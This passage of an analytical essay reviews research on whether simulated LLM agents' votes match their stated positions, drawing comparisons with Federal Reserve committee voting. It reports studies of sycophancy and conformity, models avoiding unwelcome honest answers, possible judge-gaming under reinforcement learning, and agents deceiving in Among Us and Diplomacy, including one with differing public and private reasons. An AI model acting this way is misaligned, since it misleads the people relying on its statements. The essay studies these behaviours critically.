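The theory behind the contentiousness test is also open to question. Mooney and colleagues cite research on similarity and attraction, which mainly concerns why people like others who share their attitudes. Two people who both dislike taxes may get on well and still argue about which taxes to cut. The test also requires a model to show no statistically significant difference between topics. With enough conversations, even a trivial difference becomes significant, so a model tested on more conversations is more likely to fail. Mooney and colleagues did not run the six tests on human pairs, who might fail some of them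 too.

Two of the nine questions behind the openness score ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing with people and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions, so a yes to either suggests less openness. Mooney and colleagues don't mention reversing the answers to these. If they didn't, a consistently stubborn agent would score 2, a consistently pliable one would score 7, and an agent could score 9 only by saying both that it often changes its opinion and that it stands firm. A high score may therefore partly reflect a habit of saying yes, which could also make an agent more agreeable in conversation.

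One of the published agents with a score of 9 does seem incoherent. It gave a 5 to "Beaches are better than mountains." When its partner said it would rather be in the mountains, the agent answered that it liked both but came from the mountains, and it later called mountains "more my thing". An open-minded agent may change its view, but this one had heard hardly any argument. Comparing its rating with what it said is enough to detect the conflict, without a theory of persuasion.

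I would put most weight on the simplest test, in which preferences predicted agreement for five of the nine models. All nine failed two other tests, but this is weak evidence of incoherence until someone checks the judge's scores against human readers' scores.

### Predicting money sent in the Trust Game

A decision about money can be recorded as a number, so no judge has to interpret it. In the Trust Game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter triples that amount, and the other player decides how much to return. The sender profits only if the other player returns more than was sent, so economists use the amount sent as a measure of trust.

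In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had models play the sender as 50 personas, each with a demographic background and randomly chosen personality traits. They also asked each model to predict how these attributes would affect trust, for example by ranking age groups from most to least trusting.

The researchers then ranked the age groups by how much money their simulated members sent and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. They also compared effect sizes, meaning the share of the variation in money sent that an attribute accounts for. The table shows the median rank correlation across nine attributes.

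| What the model had to predict | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, without the rules of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the rules before asking about trust halved the correlation for two models and hardly changed it for the third. Asking for dollar amounts worked well for Gemma but not at all for the smaller Llama, and it led the models to exaggerate. All three overestimated the share of the variation due to the personality trait of openness by more than 50 percentage points.

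These correlations are rough. An attribute with two values, such as citizenship, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. If an attribute hardly affects the money sent, chance largely determines the order among 50 personas, and a mismatch with the model's prediction means little.

In another run, the agents received the model's own predictions before they played. The correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma.

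The researchers also tried to impose beliefs by giving the agents altered rankings. Even when an altered ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the original, its correlation with the money sent was only 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. When the correlation with the original was 0.20, the figures were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.14. The larger Llama's results, 0.30 and 0.20, are not far from the roughly 0.40 and 0.10 expected if its agents had ignored the altered rankings. Researchers who want to simulate a society in which the old are more generous than the young therefore can't rely on telling the agents so.

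Beliefs about age groups differ considerably from Tolland's view of its own vote. A further experiment came closer by asking each model to forecast how much a single persona would send over up to six rounds. The other player followed a script and returned $1, $3 or $5 each time, or all it had if that was less. Forecasts were generally less accurate for rounds further ahead, except for the smaller Llama when the other player returned $3 or $5.

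All three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Mannekote and colleagues suggested models that reason at length before answering might be more consistent.

### Asking about the act itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest successor and covers eleven models, most of them newer. It compares survey questions about broad personality traits with questions about a particular act. Before a card game that measures risk-taking, for instance, a broad question was whether the model was cautious in general, and a specific one was whether it intended to flip cards carefully in this game. The other tasks measured sycophancy (here, giving in to a group), honesty about the model's own confidence, and implicit bias.

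When the survey and the task were part of one conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated at 0.40 on average with behaviour on the risk, sycophancy and honesty tasks. Studies of people find correlations of about 0.25 to 0.50 between intention and behaviour. For the broad traits, the highest correlation on any of these tasks was 0.07. This suggests that asking Tolland whether it intends to vote for reopening would predict its vote better than asking whether it is agreeable.

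The correlation varied widely between models. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had reported. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal.

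### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Several researchers have applied this distinction to language models, but they disagree about what counts as a choice.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu, Wang and Han, compares the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. In one example, the model first says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and later decides whether to divert a trolley. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Shen, Clark and Mitra, compares the values that six models state with the actions they favour across cultures and social topics. The researchers found substantial gaps that varied in size by value, culture and topic.

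Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley decision is still hypothetical, because it has no consequences for the model. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to have circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

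The models also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, so a model would choose the alternative about 86% of the time, other things being equal. Asking a model in general terms whether it values honesty could easily fail to reveal this. But Wang and colleagues did not separately ask the models to state their preferences, so their results don't measure the difference between what the models say they prefer and what they choose.

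Their objection matters when researchers want to learn what a model is disposed to do, because a choice that the model must act on is better evidence of that than a hypothetical one. In a simulated school board, however, the vote is itself hypothetical, because no classroom opens or closes. An imagined decision is therefore a fair comparison, since the simulation has to produce a character whose imagined acts fit its words.

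### Training agents to stay in character

One way to try to make an agent act on its stated position is to remind it of that position. In the Trust Game, reminders helped the Llama models but not Gemma. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on a larger scale. It had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. Putting a model's own ranking into its instructions made a few models modestly more consistent but many less so, including the Claude models. The paper cites earlier work in which reminders improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six, so the length of the list may be part of the problem.

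Training is a stronger remedy. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play a patient, a student and an ordinary conversation partner. Untrained models often fell out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist.

They defined three measures of consistency, all of which rely on an automatic judge:

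- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of an agent's utterances that fit the persona in its prompt.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of utterances, after the first, that contradict nothing the agent said earlier.
- Q&A consistency is the share of questions about the persona to which the conversation so far implies the same answer as the prompt.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. The model held conversations, the judge scored each utterance, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% over the untrained model in ordinary conversation, 37.6% in the patient role and 20.6% in the student role. In an earlier test, the untrained model had scored 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82 on these roles. If it started from similar scores here, training raised them to roughly 0.98,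 0.90 and 0.99.

Because a judge provided both the reward and the final scores, the model may have learned partly to satisfy the judge. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten conversations also improved. It is unclear how reliable the judge is. The paper's text gives agreement (kappa) of 0.400 between the judge and people and 0.063 among people, while its tables give 0.552 and 0.303.

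None of the three measures includes an act such as a vote. Kocielnik and colleagues provide some evidence that making a model's statements more consistent isn't enough to make its behaviour match them. When they used prompts, not training, to give models personas, the models' self-reports usually became more stable from one conversation to another. But if a model's behaviour hadn't followed its self-reports across conversations before, it still didn't with a persona.

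Line-to-line consistency is the closest of the three to stance-vote consistency, since a vote could count as the agent's last line. Using it as a reward for a simulated board would be risky, because the members might come to vote very consistently by learning never to be persuaded. Suppose Tolland speaks ten times, changes its mind after the fifth and repeats its new position in every later turn. The last five turns all contradict something Tolland said earlier, so only four of the nine scored turns pass. An agent that never changed its mind would pass on all nine. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own reward may penalise justified changes of view.

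### Unsettled answers and questions that change the act

An agent can answer a survey question even when it has no settled position. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by letting models answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. When comparing values in the abstract, every model gave one of these neutral answers at least 48% of the time. A survey that forced a choice would have produced a complete ranking from the same models.

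Dropping the neutral answers also raised the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-405B's stated values and its forced choices in the dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained to compare. A researcher could therefore report a large or small gap between the same model's stated values and its choices, depending on which answers the survey allowed.

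Simulated answers can also conflict with each other. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had models rate how harmful various claims were, first as men, then as women and then as an average person. If men give a claim a 2 and women a 4, the average person's rating has to fall between them. It did so for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt tested. None of the nine models passed the full set of checks. The study concerns groups, not individual agents, but it is a reason not to treat a single rating as a firm record of what an agent thinks.

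Researchers can check how settled a simulated agent's answer is by asking many fresh copies of the agent the same question in different words. If 11 of 20 copies of Tolland favour reopening and 9 oppose it, Tolland has no settled position that a vote could contradict.

The other difficulty is that asking may change what the agent does. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each task both in the same conversation as the survey and in a new one where the model couldn't see its survey answers. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour in each case.

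| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When self-reports and behaviour were separated, the link between them mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The self-reports on sycophancy were fairly similar in both settings, with a correlation of 0.59, so the change was mainly in the behaviour. On average, how sycophantic a model was in one setting did not predict how sycophantic it was in the other, and for Qwen 235B the pattern almost completely reversed, with a correlation of −0.96. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this by models' tendency to adopt a behaviour they are asked to evaluate, even without an instruction to do so.

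Giving in to a group is probably closer to what happens on a school board than flipping cards is. If Tolland can see its survey answer during the meeting, it may vote yes because it has just read that it favours reopening. If it can't see the answer, as in Latent Profiling, a mismatch between the answer and the vote may only mean that Tolland's position depended on the conversation in which it gave that answer.

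Researchers could separate these effects by running the same meeting in two versions. In one, the agents answer the survey and keep their answers in view. In the other, copies of the agents answer, and the originals go into the meeting without having seen the questions. A systematic difference in votes between the two versions would show how much the survey had influenced the agents' votes.

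## Persuasion, conformity and deception before a vote

Tolland argued for reopening and then voted against it. A colleague may have persuaded Tolland in between. Tolland may have yielded to a majority it still disagreed with. Or it may have argued for reopening only to mislead the others.

If a colleague persuaded Tolland, the transcript should contain a new argument or fact between the speech and the vote, and perhaps a remark such as "I'm now convinced." If Tolland gave in to the group, most of its colleagues will have spoken against reopening, and Tolland may have gone quiet or softened its tone. The two cases often look the same, because a colleague who argues against reopening also reveals which side she is on. A successful lie may leave no trace in the transcript.

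Researchers can learn more with private polls after each round, like those in Jang and colleagues' study.

| What happened | Poll at the time of the speech | Poll just before the vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague persuaded Tolland | Yes | No | No |
| Tolland yielded when it voted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolland spoke to mislead | No | No | No |
| Tolland yielded when it spoke, then voted its own view | No | No | No |

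The last two rows are identical, so a poll can't distinguish a liar from a timid member who praised the motion because everyone else did. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of the agent's private reasons for its speech.

### Private polls after every round

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some runs, one or three agents were adversaries that kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers privately asked each ordinary agent for its answer, and a judge model labelled what the agent had said in the chat.

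Without adversaries, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%, averaged over six models and three sets of questions. With three adversaries, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in the chat in only 19.7%.

In the turns where an agent privately gave the false answer, its public message endorsed that answer in 34.3% of cases, ignored it in 36.6%, hedged in 21.2% and rejected it in 7.4%. If these agents had voted for their private answers, their latest messages would have clearly supported only about a third of the votes. Most of the other votes would have been unclear, and a few would have seemed to contradict the message.

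Changes of answer during a round explain little of the overall gap, because 87.7% of the false private answers were already there before the round began. They may still explain some of those contradictions, since an agent could reject the claim early in a round and change its answer before the poll.

The agents might also have been summarising the discussion rather than giving their own view. Huang and colleagues therefore asked again, this time explicitly for the agent's own answer, and agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. The figure was the same when the researchers hid which earlier messages were the agent's own. Jang and colleagues found that many agents changed sides when their own turns were deleted, which seems to conflict with this result, but Huang and colleagues removed only the agent's name and left the words in place.

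It is harder to tell whether agents changed their answers because of the arguments or because other agents had switched. An agent's chance of switching in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66% when at least five had. This rise suggests conformity, but the arguments could also explain it. All the agents in a run used the same model and read the same chat, so a discussion that had convinced five of them would probably convince a sixth anyway.

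Yielding in public may also change an agent's private answer. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that spoke first in a round and had privately held the true answer up to that point. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% held it privately after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have changed their answers, or they may already have been wavering. The researchers say only a controlled intervention could determine which.

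Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured withholding and internalisation separately in rounds where an agent's last private answer differed from the majority of the statements it could see. If the agent then stated the majority's answer, they counted this as withholding. If its private answer had also changed in that round, they counted it as both withholding and internalisation.

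The name "withholding" is slightly misleading, because it includes agents that changed their minds. Suppose agents have 100 such opportunities to dissent. They state the majority's answer 60 times, and in 45 of those cases their private answer has changed too. The withholding rate *c* is 0.60 and the internalisation rate *a* is 45/60, or 0.75. Only the other 15 cases count as yielding, as defined in the table above.

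Mansuri and colleagues use these rates to work out when discussion can rescue a group from a wrong majority. Agents that state their dissent prompt others to reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves agents towards the right answer. A small correct minority grows if it gains more members through open dissent than it loses through internalisation:

(1 − c) × γ > c × a

The group can therefore recover only if *c* is below a critical rate, γ / (γ + a). With γ at 0.6, the critical rate is about 0.55 when *a* is 0.5 and about 0.86 when *a* is 0.1. So a group can recover despite a lot of polite agreement, as long as its members privately keep their own views.

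In a test of nine models, agents had to pool their private clues to find the answer. Telling them to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on withholding, but it lowered internalisation and made discussion more useful.

In a follow-up with four models, the researchers forced agents to state their private answers, which improved the results only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini-3.8-flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. If that is typical of newer models, private polls may reveal few agents that conform only in public, because their private answers change with their statements. The agents in these experiments could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the results may not apply to a board whose members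 argue freely.

### Opposition that nobody voices

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), agents went along with a group in public despite having been given opposing views. Each discussion had 20 agents, of whom 16 were told that they privately opposed a policy, such as compulsory office attendance, and four that they supported it. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the opponents did not oppose the policy when they spoke.

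The instructions encouraged this by telling opponents that they wanted to fit in and giving them reasons to think they were in the minority. When YS removed both, the range was still 52% to 92%. After a new speaker voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone agreed, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in only 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, and in 26% or fewer for the other seven models.

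YS scored conformity crudely, by searching each statement for words such as "oppose" or "reasonable". Neutral statements counted as conforming, so a member like Prewitt, who only asked practical questions, could count as a conformist. The method agreed with human readers in 82% of the scenarios they checked. YS also polled agents privately only before the discussion, so some of the apparent conformists may have changed their minds.

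If these agents voted in public, many would probably vote as they had spoken. They would score well on stance-vote consistency while hiding their private positions in both their speeches and their votes. In a secret ballot, the same agents might vote against the policy, and the score would fall even though their private positions were the same.

YS's agents did not voice their opposition, while Huang and colleagues' agents adopted a falsehood without voicing it. Huang and colleagues relate the difference to research on people, in which majorities mostly change what individuals say in public and persistent minorities have more effect on private judgment. That may be right, but the experiments also differ in that YS assigned agents opinions about social norms, while Huang and colleagues tested facts that the models mostly knew.

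Agents may also misjudge what the group thinks. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), ambiguous public comments led agents from nine models away from correct private judgments. Showing them the group's recorded private judgments often corrected the error. Researchers could try the same with Tolland. If it votes yes after learning that most of its colleagues privately favour reopening, it had probably misjudged their views, though it might just be conforming to the newly revealed majority. The controls in *Phantom Consensus* could not fully separate social influence from the persuasive content of the comments.

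### Checking the reasons

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) examined the reasons agents gave, rather than polling them, in 120 simulated deliberations on child welfare and housing policy. In each deliberation, three agents each argued for one option over three rounds. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value such as security, simplicity or tolerance of risk, then read the debate and ranked the options.

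Sela looked for artificial consensus, in which evaluators choose the same option whatever values they are supposed to represent. The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so any false agreement had to come from the debate, the way the options were described, or tendencies the models shared.

An index measures how concentrated the seven evaluators' first choices were on one option. It runs from 14.3%, when they split 3–2–2, to 100%, when they all agree. With the same model in every role, the index averaged 70.9% on child welfare and 46.0% on housing. With a different small model for each evaluator role, it fell to 46.1% and 22.9%. The leading option's share fell from about 5.6 of the seven first choices to 4.5 on child welfare, and from about 4.5 to 3.4 on housing.

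Sela concludes that mixing models reduces artificial consensus. But every single-model panel used Mistral-7B, so the improvement may come partly from replacing that model. Single-model panels using the other models would have shown how much the mixture itself contributed.

Sela also suspects that persuasive arguments in the debate pulled evaluators away from their assigned values. The main evidence is that rewriting the child welfare options to sound equally attractive hardly changed the concentration. But the evaluators did not rank the options before reading the debate, so nobody knows whether the debate changed their preferences. Some of the agreement on child welfare may be reasonable, since the winning option offered families more resources than the others.

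After the rankings, Claude Sonnet 4 checked coherence by scoring from 0 to 1 how well an evaluator's written reasoning was grounded in the evaluator's assigned value. It received the reasoning, the value and a definition of the value, but not the ranking or the debate, so that it would not favour evaluators for choosing a particular option. The reasoning could still mention an option by name.

The judge never saw the votes, so the check can't detect a vote that contradicts the reasoning. An evaluator could write a careful argument for caution, rank the riskiest option first and still score 1. Sela's check tests whether an agent's reasons fit its role. Stance-vote consistency is a separate test of whether the agent's vote matches its statements, and a simulation can fail either one.

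The average score was about 0.75 on both topics. Sela then weighted evaluators by their scores, so those with poorly grounded reasoning counted for less. On child welfare, this reduced concentration from 46.1% to 40.8%. On housing, concentration rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two kinds of evaluator with the highest scores both tended to favour deregulation. Giving more weight to evaluators with better-grounded reasoning can therefore reduce the range of opinion on a panel.

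The scores were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two scorings of the same reasoning. Scores from GPT-5.2 correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. Sela did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the two models may agree only because they use similar criteria for what counts as arguing from security.

Sela concludes from three abandoned designs that models of around eight billion parameters either hold a position or give it up, without weighing an argument and rejecting it. Evaluators tended to give up their position completely when they saw even one relevant counter-argument, but changed no votes in ten runs when they re-read their own reasoning to check it against their value. Larger models may do better, but a change of vote after a good argument is not enough to show that the agent considered it.

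An agent's public reasons can also differ from its private ones. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent said both in public and off the record that it worried a bill was too weakly enforced. In public it used this concern to argue for endorsing the bill as a tactical step, but off the record it gave the same concern as its reason to oppose the bill. It acknowledged only off the record that opposing the endorsement could strain its working relationships. A judge who read only the public reasons would have found them coherent.

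### Games in which a mismatch can be good play

In some games, deception is part of an agent's role. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied agents playing a version of *Among Us*, in which two imposters hide among eight players and try to eliminate the rest. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. Annotators labelled the imposters' behaviour in 48 matches, and the researchers used these annotations to derive 23 labels for types of deception.

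The label Vote/Chat Inconsistency applies when an imposter deliberately takes one position in the chat and another in its vote to conceal its intent. The reported kappas, 0.792 between human annotators and 0.709 between a human and the judge model, pool all 23 labels. In the 192 matches of the first experiment, Vote/Chat Inconsistency was assigned only 24 times, out of about 11,200 labels in total, so the judge could have been wrong about all 24 with hardly any effect on the pooled kappa.

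Other evidence about this label is mixed. Two annotators working separately both came up with it, but a third, who labelled five matches without seeing their categories, had only a broader category for strategic voting. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the second annotator labelled all 48 matches or only ten of them, which affects how strong the human agreement figure is as evidence.

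The mismatches did not clearly help the imposters. Across 192 matches, the correlation between the number of mismatches per match and an imposter win was −0.117. The standard error is about 0.07, so the true correlation could be zero.

The label may be rare because an imposter who lies in this game usually has reason to vote as it spoke. The judge found 1,610 cases in which an imposter accused an innocent player, and an imposter who does that usually wants the player ejected, so its vote can match its lie. Comparing votes with statements would miss almost all deception of this kind. The 24 cases also exclude honest players, whom the judge didn't label, so they don't show how often agents in general voted against their words.

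Unlike the readers in *Point of Order*, the judge saw the imposters' private reasons for their votes. The label requires a deliberate mismatch, which would be hard to establish from the chat and the vote alone.

Diplomacy is a board game in which players form alliances to conquer territory. Their negotiations are private and do not bind their later moves, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) compared each model's promises with its moves in eight games in which it played France. One judge model picked out France's promises from the negotiations, and another checked whether France's next set of orders kept them.

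Gemini-2.5-Flash broke the smallest share of its promises and Kimi-K2 the largest. Models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack. Comparing a promise with the very next orders leaves little time for plans to change, which makes this a cleaner test than a long meeting. It still depends on interpretation. When a message could contain several promises, the researchers used the one the judge was most confident about. A model may also break a promise by mistake rather than to betray another player.

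*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart. Agents play games in which everyone knows the payoffs. They publicly announce what they will do and then privately choose an action, so researchers can calculate whether an agent gained by breaking its word. Two models may break promises equally often, one mainly when it gains from doing so and the other indiscriminately. School boards have no table of payoffs, so researchers would have to give the agent a private goal. If Tolland is told to please the parents while keeping the school closed, arguing for reopening and then voting no serves that goal well.

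### Which mismatches should count as failures

A score that counts every mismatch between an agent's statements and its vote as a failure penalises agents for changing their minds after hearing others and for playing a deceptive role well. But if researchers excuse every mismatch because it might have a good explanation, every simulation scores 100%, including one whose agents vote at random.

One compromise is to excuse a mismatch only if the agent gave a reason for its change before voting. Another is to excuse it only if the agent's private poll changed between its speech and its vote. The two rules give different results:

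| Cause of the mismatch | Rule that requires a stated reason | Rule that requires a changed poll |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, and said so | Pass | Pass |
| Persuaded, but said nothing | Fail | Pass |
| Yielded to the majority when voting | Pass if it gave a pretext | Fail |
| Spoke to mislead | Pass if it gave a pretext | Fail |
| Lost track of its own argument | Usually fail | Pass |

Requiring agents to give a reason for changing position adds little work, because the evidence is already in the transcript. Readers can also check whether the reason refers to something that happened in the meeting. But the rule would fail many agents that had changed position without saying so, as most of Huang and colleagues' agents did. It is also easy to satisfy insincerely, and agents trained on such a score could learn to say "I'm now convinced" before any vote that contradicts their earlier statements.

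A change in an agent's poll answer identifies persuasion that the agent never voiced and reveals agents that merely yield. But a poll taken just before the vote is weak evidence, because the same model reads the same transcript and answers nearly the same question. The poll and the vote will usually agree, whatever caused the change.

This matters most for agents that can no longer see what they said, as could happen in *Point of Order*. Jang and colleagues found that agents changed sides in private polls after their own turns were hidden. A rule that accepts any changed poll would therefore fail to flag one of the most likely faults in a simulated meeting.

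I would use the poll to find when an agent changed its position, then look for a reason there. If Tolland's poll answer changed from yes to no in the third round, something in that round should explain it, whether or not Tolland mentioned it. Researchers can test the explanation by rerunning the meeting from the end of the second round with several copies of Tolland. In some runs they remove the new argument, and in others they keep it but hide how many colleagues agree with it.

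If the copies stay at yes only when the argument is missing, the argument probably persuaded Tolland. If they stay at yes when the head count is hidden, Tolland was more likely following the majority. If they switch in every version, neither the argument nor the head count explains the change, and researchers should check whether Tolland's own speech was still in view.

These reruns would be too expensive for every vote, but researchers could rerun a random sample of mismatches and report how many had each cause. An agent's score should drop if it lost track of an argument, but not if it was persuaded. Yielding is harder to classify because people on real committees also hide their dissent, so it is a fault only if simulated members yield more or less often than real ones. If an agent's role is to deceive, researchers should score its vote against its private goal and ignore its public statements.

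## How closely people's votes follow their words

To judge whether simulated members vote against their own speeches too often or too rarely, researchers need to know how often real members do. Some of the best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, whose transcripts show what members said about a proposal and how they voted on it.

### Voiced and formal dissent at the Federal Reserve

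Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared speeches with votes at meetings from 1989 to 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chairman. Greenspan proposed an interest rate and a "bias", which indicated the likelier direction of the next change. *Documenting FOMC Voting Patterns* describes how Meade searched the transcripts for each member's explicitly stated preferences and compared them with Greenspan's proposals.

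The committee has seats for seven governors and five of the twelve regional bank presidents, but all twelve presidents attend and give their views, as the economist Laehner explains. The transcripts therefore include people who had no vote that day.

| | Disagreed with the proposed rate | Disagreed with the proposed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Members without a vote | 19.3% of 477 statements | 20.3% of 376 |
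| Members with a vote | 11.8% of 728 | 19.1% of 641 |

In the official votes, which covered the rate and the bias together, members dissented only 7.5% of the time.

These are corrected figures. In the original article, Meade reported that 28% of voting members disagreed with the interest rate, nearly four times the rate of formal dissent, and wrote that voters "frequently advocated one policy but voted for another". The corrected figure of 11.8% is only about one and a half times the rate of dissent. Meade maintains that the conclusions still hold. That seems right if we also count disagreement about the bias.

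The corrected percentages allow a rough estimate of how often the real committee's votes matched what its members said. Out of 732 votes, they correspond to about 86 objections to the rate, 122 objections to the bias and 55 dissents. Some members may have objected to both, so between 122 and 208 votes followed an objection. If every dissenter had objected aloud, between 67 and 153 of those votes were still yes. A strict judge who counted each of these yes votes as inconsistent would give the committee a consistency score between 79% and 91%.

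The mismatch is much larger among members who had objected, only 26% to 45% of whom voted no. A simulated committee in which every objector voted no would score 100% on consistency but be quite unlike the real one.

Members with a vote also disagreed with the rate less often than members without one, and the difference is statistically significant. They may have softened their remarks because they expected to vote yes. But the members without a vote were all regional presidents, while those with a vote included the governors, so the two groups may have had different views. Since the presidents take turns voting, comparing the same president's remarks in voting and non-voting years would help separate these explanations.

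### Why a member can object and still vote yes

At the Federal Reserve, a yes vote often means that a member accepts the decision, even if she would have preferred another. Michael Moskow, then president of the Chicago Fed, said in 2007 that the Fed placed great importance on uniting around the consensus. He added that members might express other opinions in the discussion, but most votes were unanimous (quoted in Wrightson's compilation of statements by Fed officials).

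Meade suggests that members dissent only when the proposed rate is far enough from the one they prefer. For example, a member who wants a rate of 5.5% may object to the chairman's proposal of 5.25% but vote for it anyway, whereas she would formally dissent from 4.75%. Her speech and her yes vote are then compatible, because she can argue for the rate she prefers and still accept another.

A member may have several reasons to set a high threshold for dissenting. She may believe that frequent dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve as an institution, or that the chairman deserves support because he has to defend the decision before Congress. She may also voice an objection to influence a later meeting, which it can do even if she votes yes today.

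The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the Fed chair's preferred change in policy has passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. Debate still influences how the committee frames its options and assesses risks, but a simulation in which one good speech regularly changes the decision would probably exaggerate its effect.

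Other bodies have different norms, so the Federal Reserve's figure shouldn't be the target for a simulated school board. Meade reports that members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in 17% of votes on average in the years after mid-1998. She also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, in which the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private conference votes but 9% in official decisions. That study compares two votes rather than a speech with a vote, but it shows how much disagreement an official record can leave out.

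### Publication and private intentions

Members may speak differently if they know outsiders will read what they said. In 1993 the committee decided to start releasing full transcripts, which it publishes about five years later. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled members who care how their statements will affect their reputations ("career concerns") and tested the model on the committee's deliberations.

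Meade and Stasavage found that members became more reluctant to voice dissent once they expected publication. In an earlier version of the paper, they report this effect for opinions on both the interest rate and the bias. Their data cover the same years as Meade's original counts, which needed a large correction, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

If members stop voicing objections but vote as before, their stance-vote consistency rises even though their private views haven't changed. They may also have their real arguments in informal conversations before the meeting. Transcripts of broadcast school board and council meetings may similarly understate disagreement, because members have an audience from the start.

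People also sometimes vote differently from how they privately said they would. *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice* (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019) compared what voters told interviewers before an election with the vote they reported afterwards. Across 62 elections in ten countries, between 17% and 29% of voters made up their minds in the final two months. Voters who changed their choice also tended to change their views of the candidates or of which issues mattered most.

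Two months of campaigning is very different from two hours in a meeting, but the result is still relevant to experiments that survey agents before they deliberate. If simulated voters always voted as they had said they would in a survey two months earlier, they would be more consistent than real voters.

### Inferring votes from speeches

Another approach is to train a program to predict votes from speeches. The program's accuracy could show how much information a speech contains about the vote, but it is easy to misread.

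In *Get out the vote*, Thomas, Pang and Lee (2006) collected 3,857 speeches from 53 debates in the US House of Representatives in 2005 and labelled each with the speaker's eventual vote on the bill. They kept only bills on which the losing side gave at least 20% of the speeches, so the debates had some real opposition. They also removed speeches containing the word "amendment", because a member may like an amendment and dislike the bill, or the reverse.

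Their program first scored each speech by its vocabulary. It then linked speeches that probably belonged on the same side, such as two speeches by one member, or speeches by two members when one referred to the other by name and seemed to agree. Finally, it chose the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = evidence against each chosen label + strength of every link between speeches with different labels

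Suppose the vocabulary of one speech scores 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no, and that of another scores 0.45 for yes and 0.55 for no. A link of strength 0.3 joins the two speeches. Labelling the first yes and the second no gives a penalty of 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.85. Labelling both yes gives a lower penalty, 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65, so the program classifies the second speaker as a supporter of the bill too.

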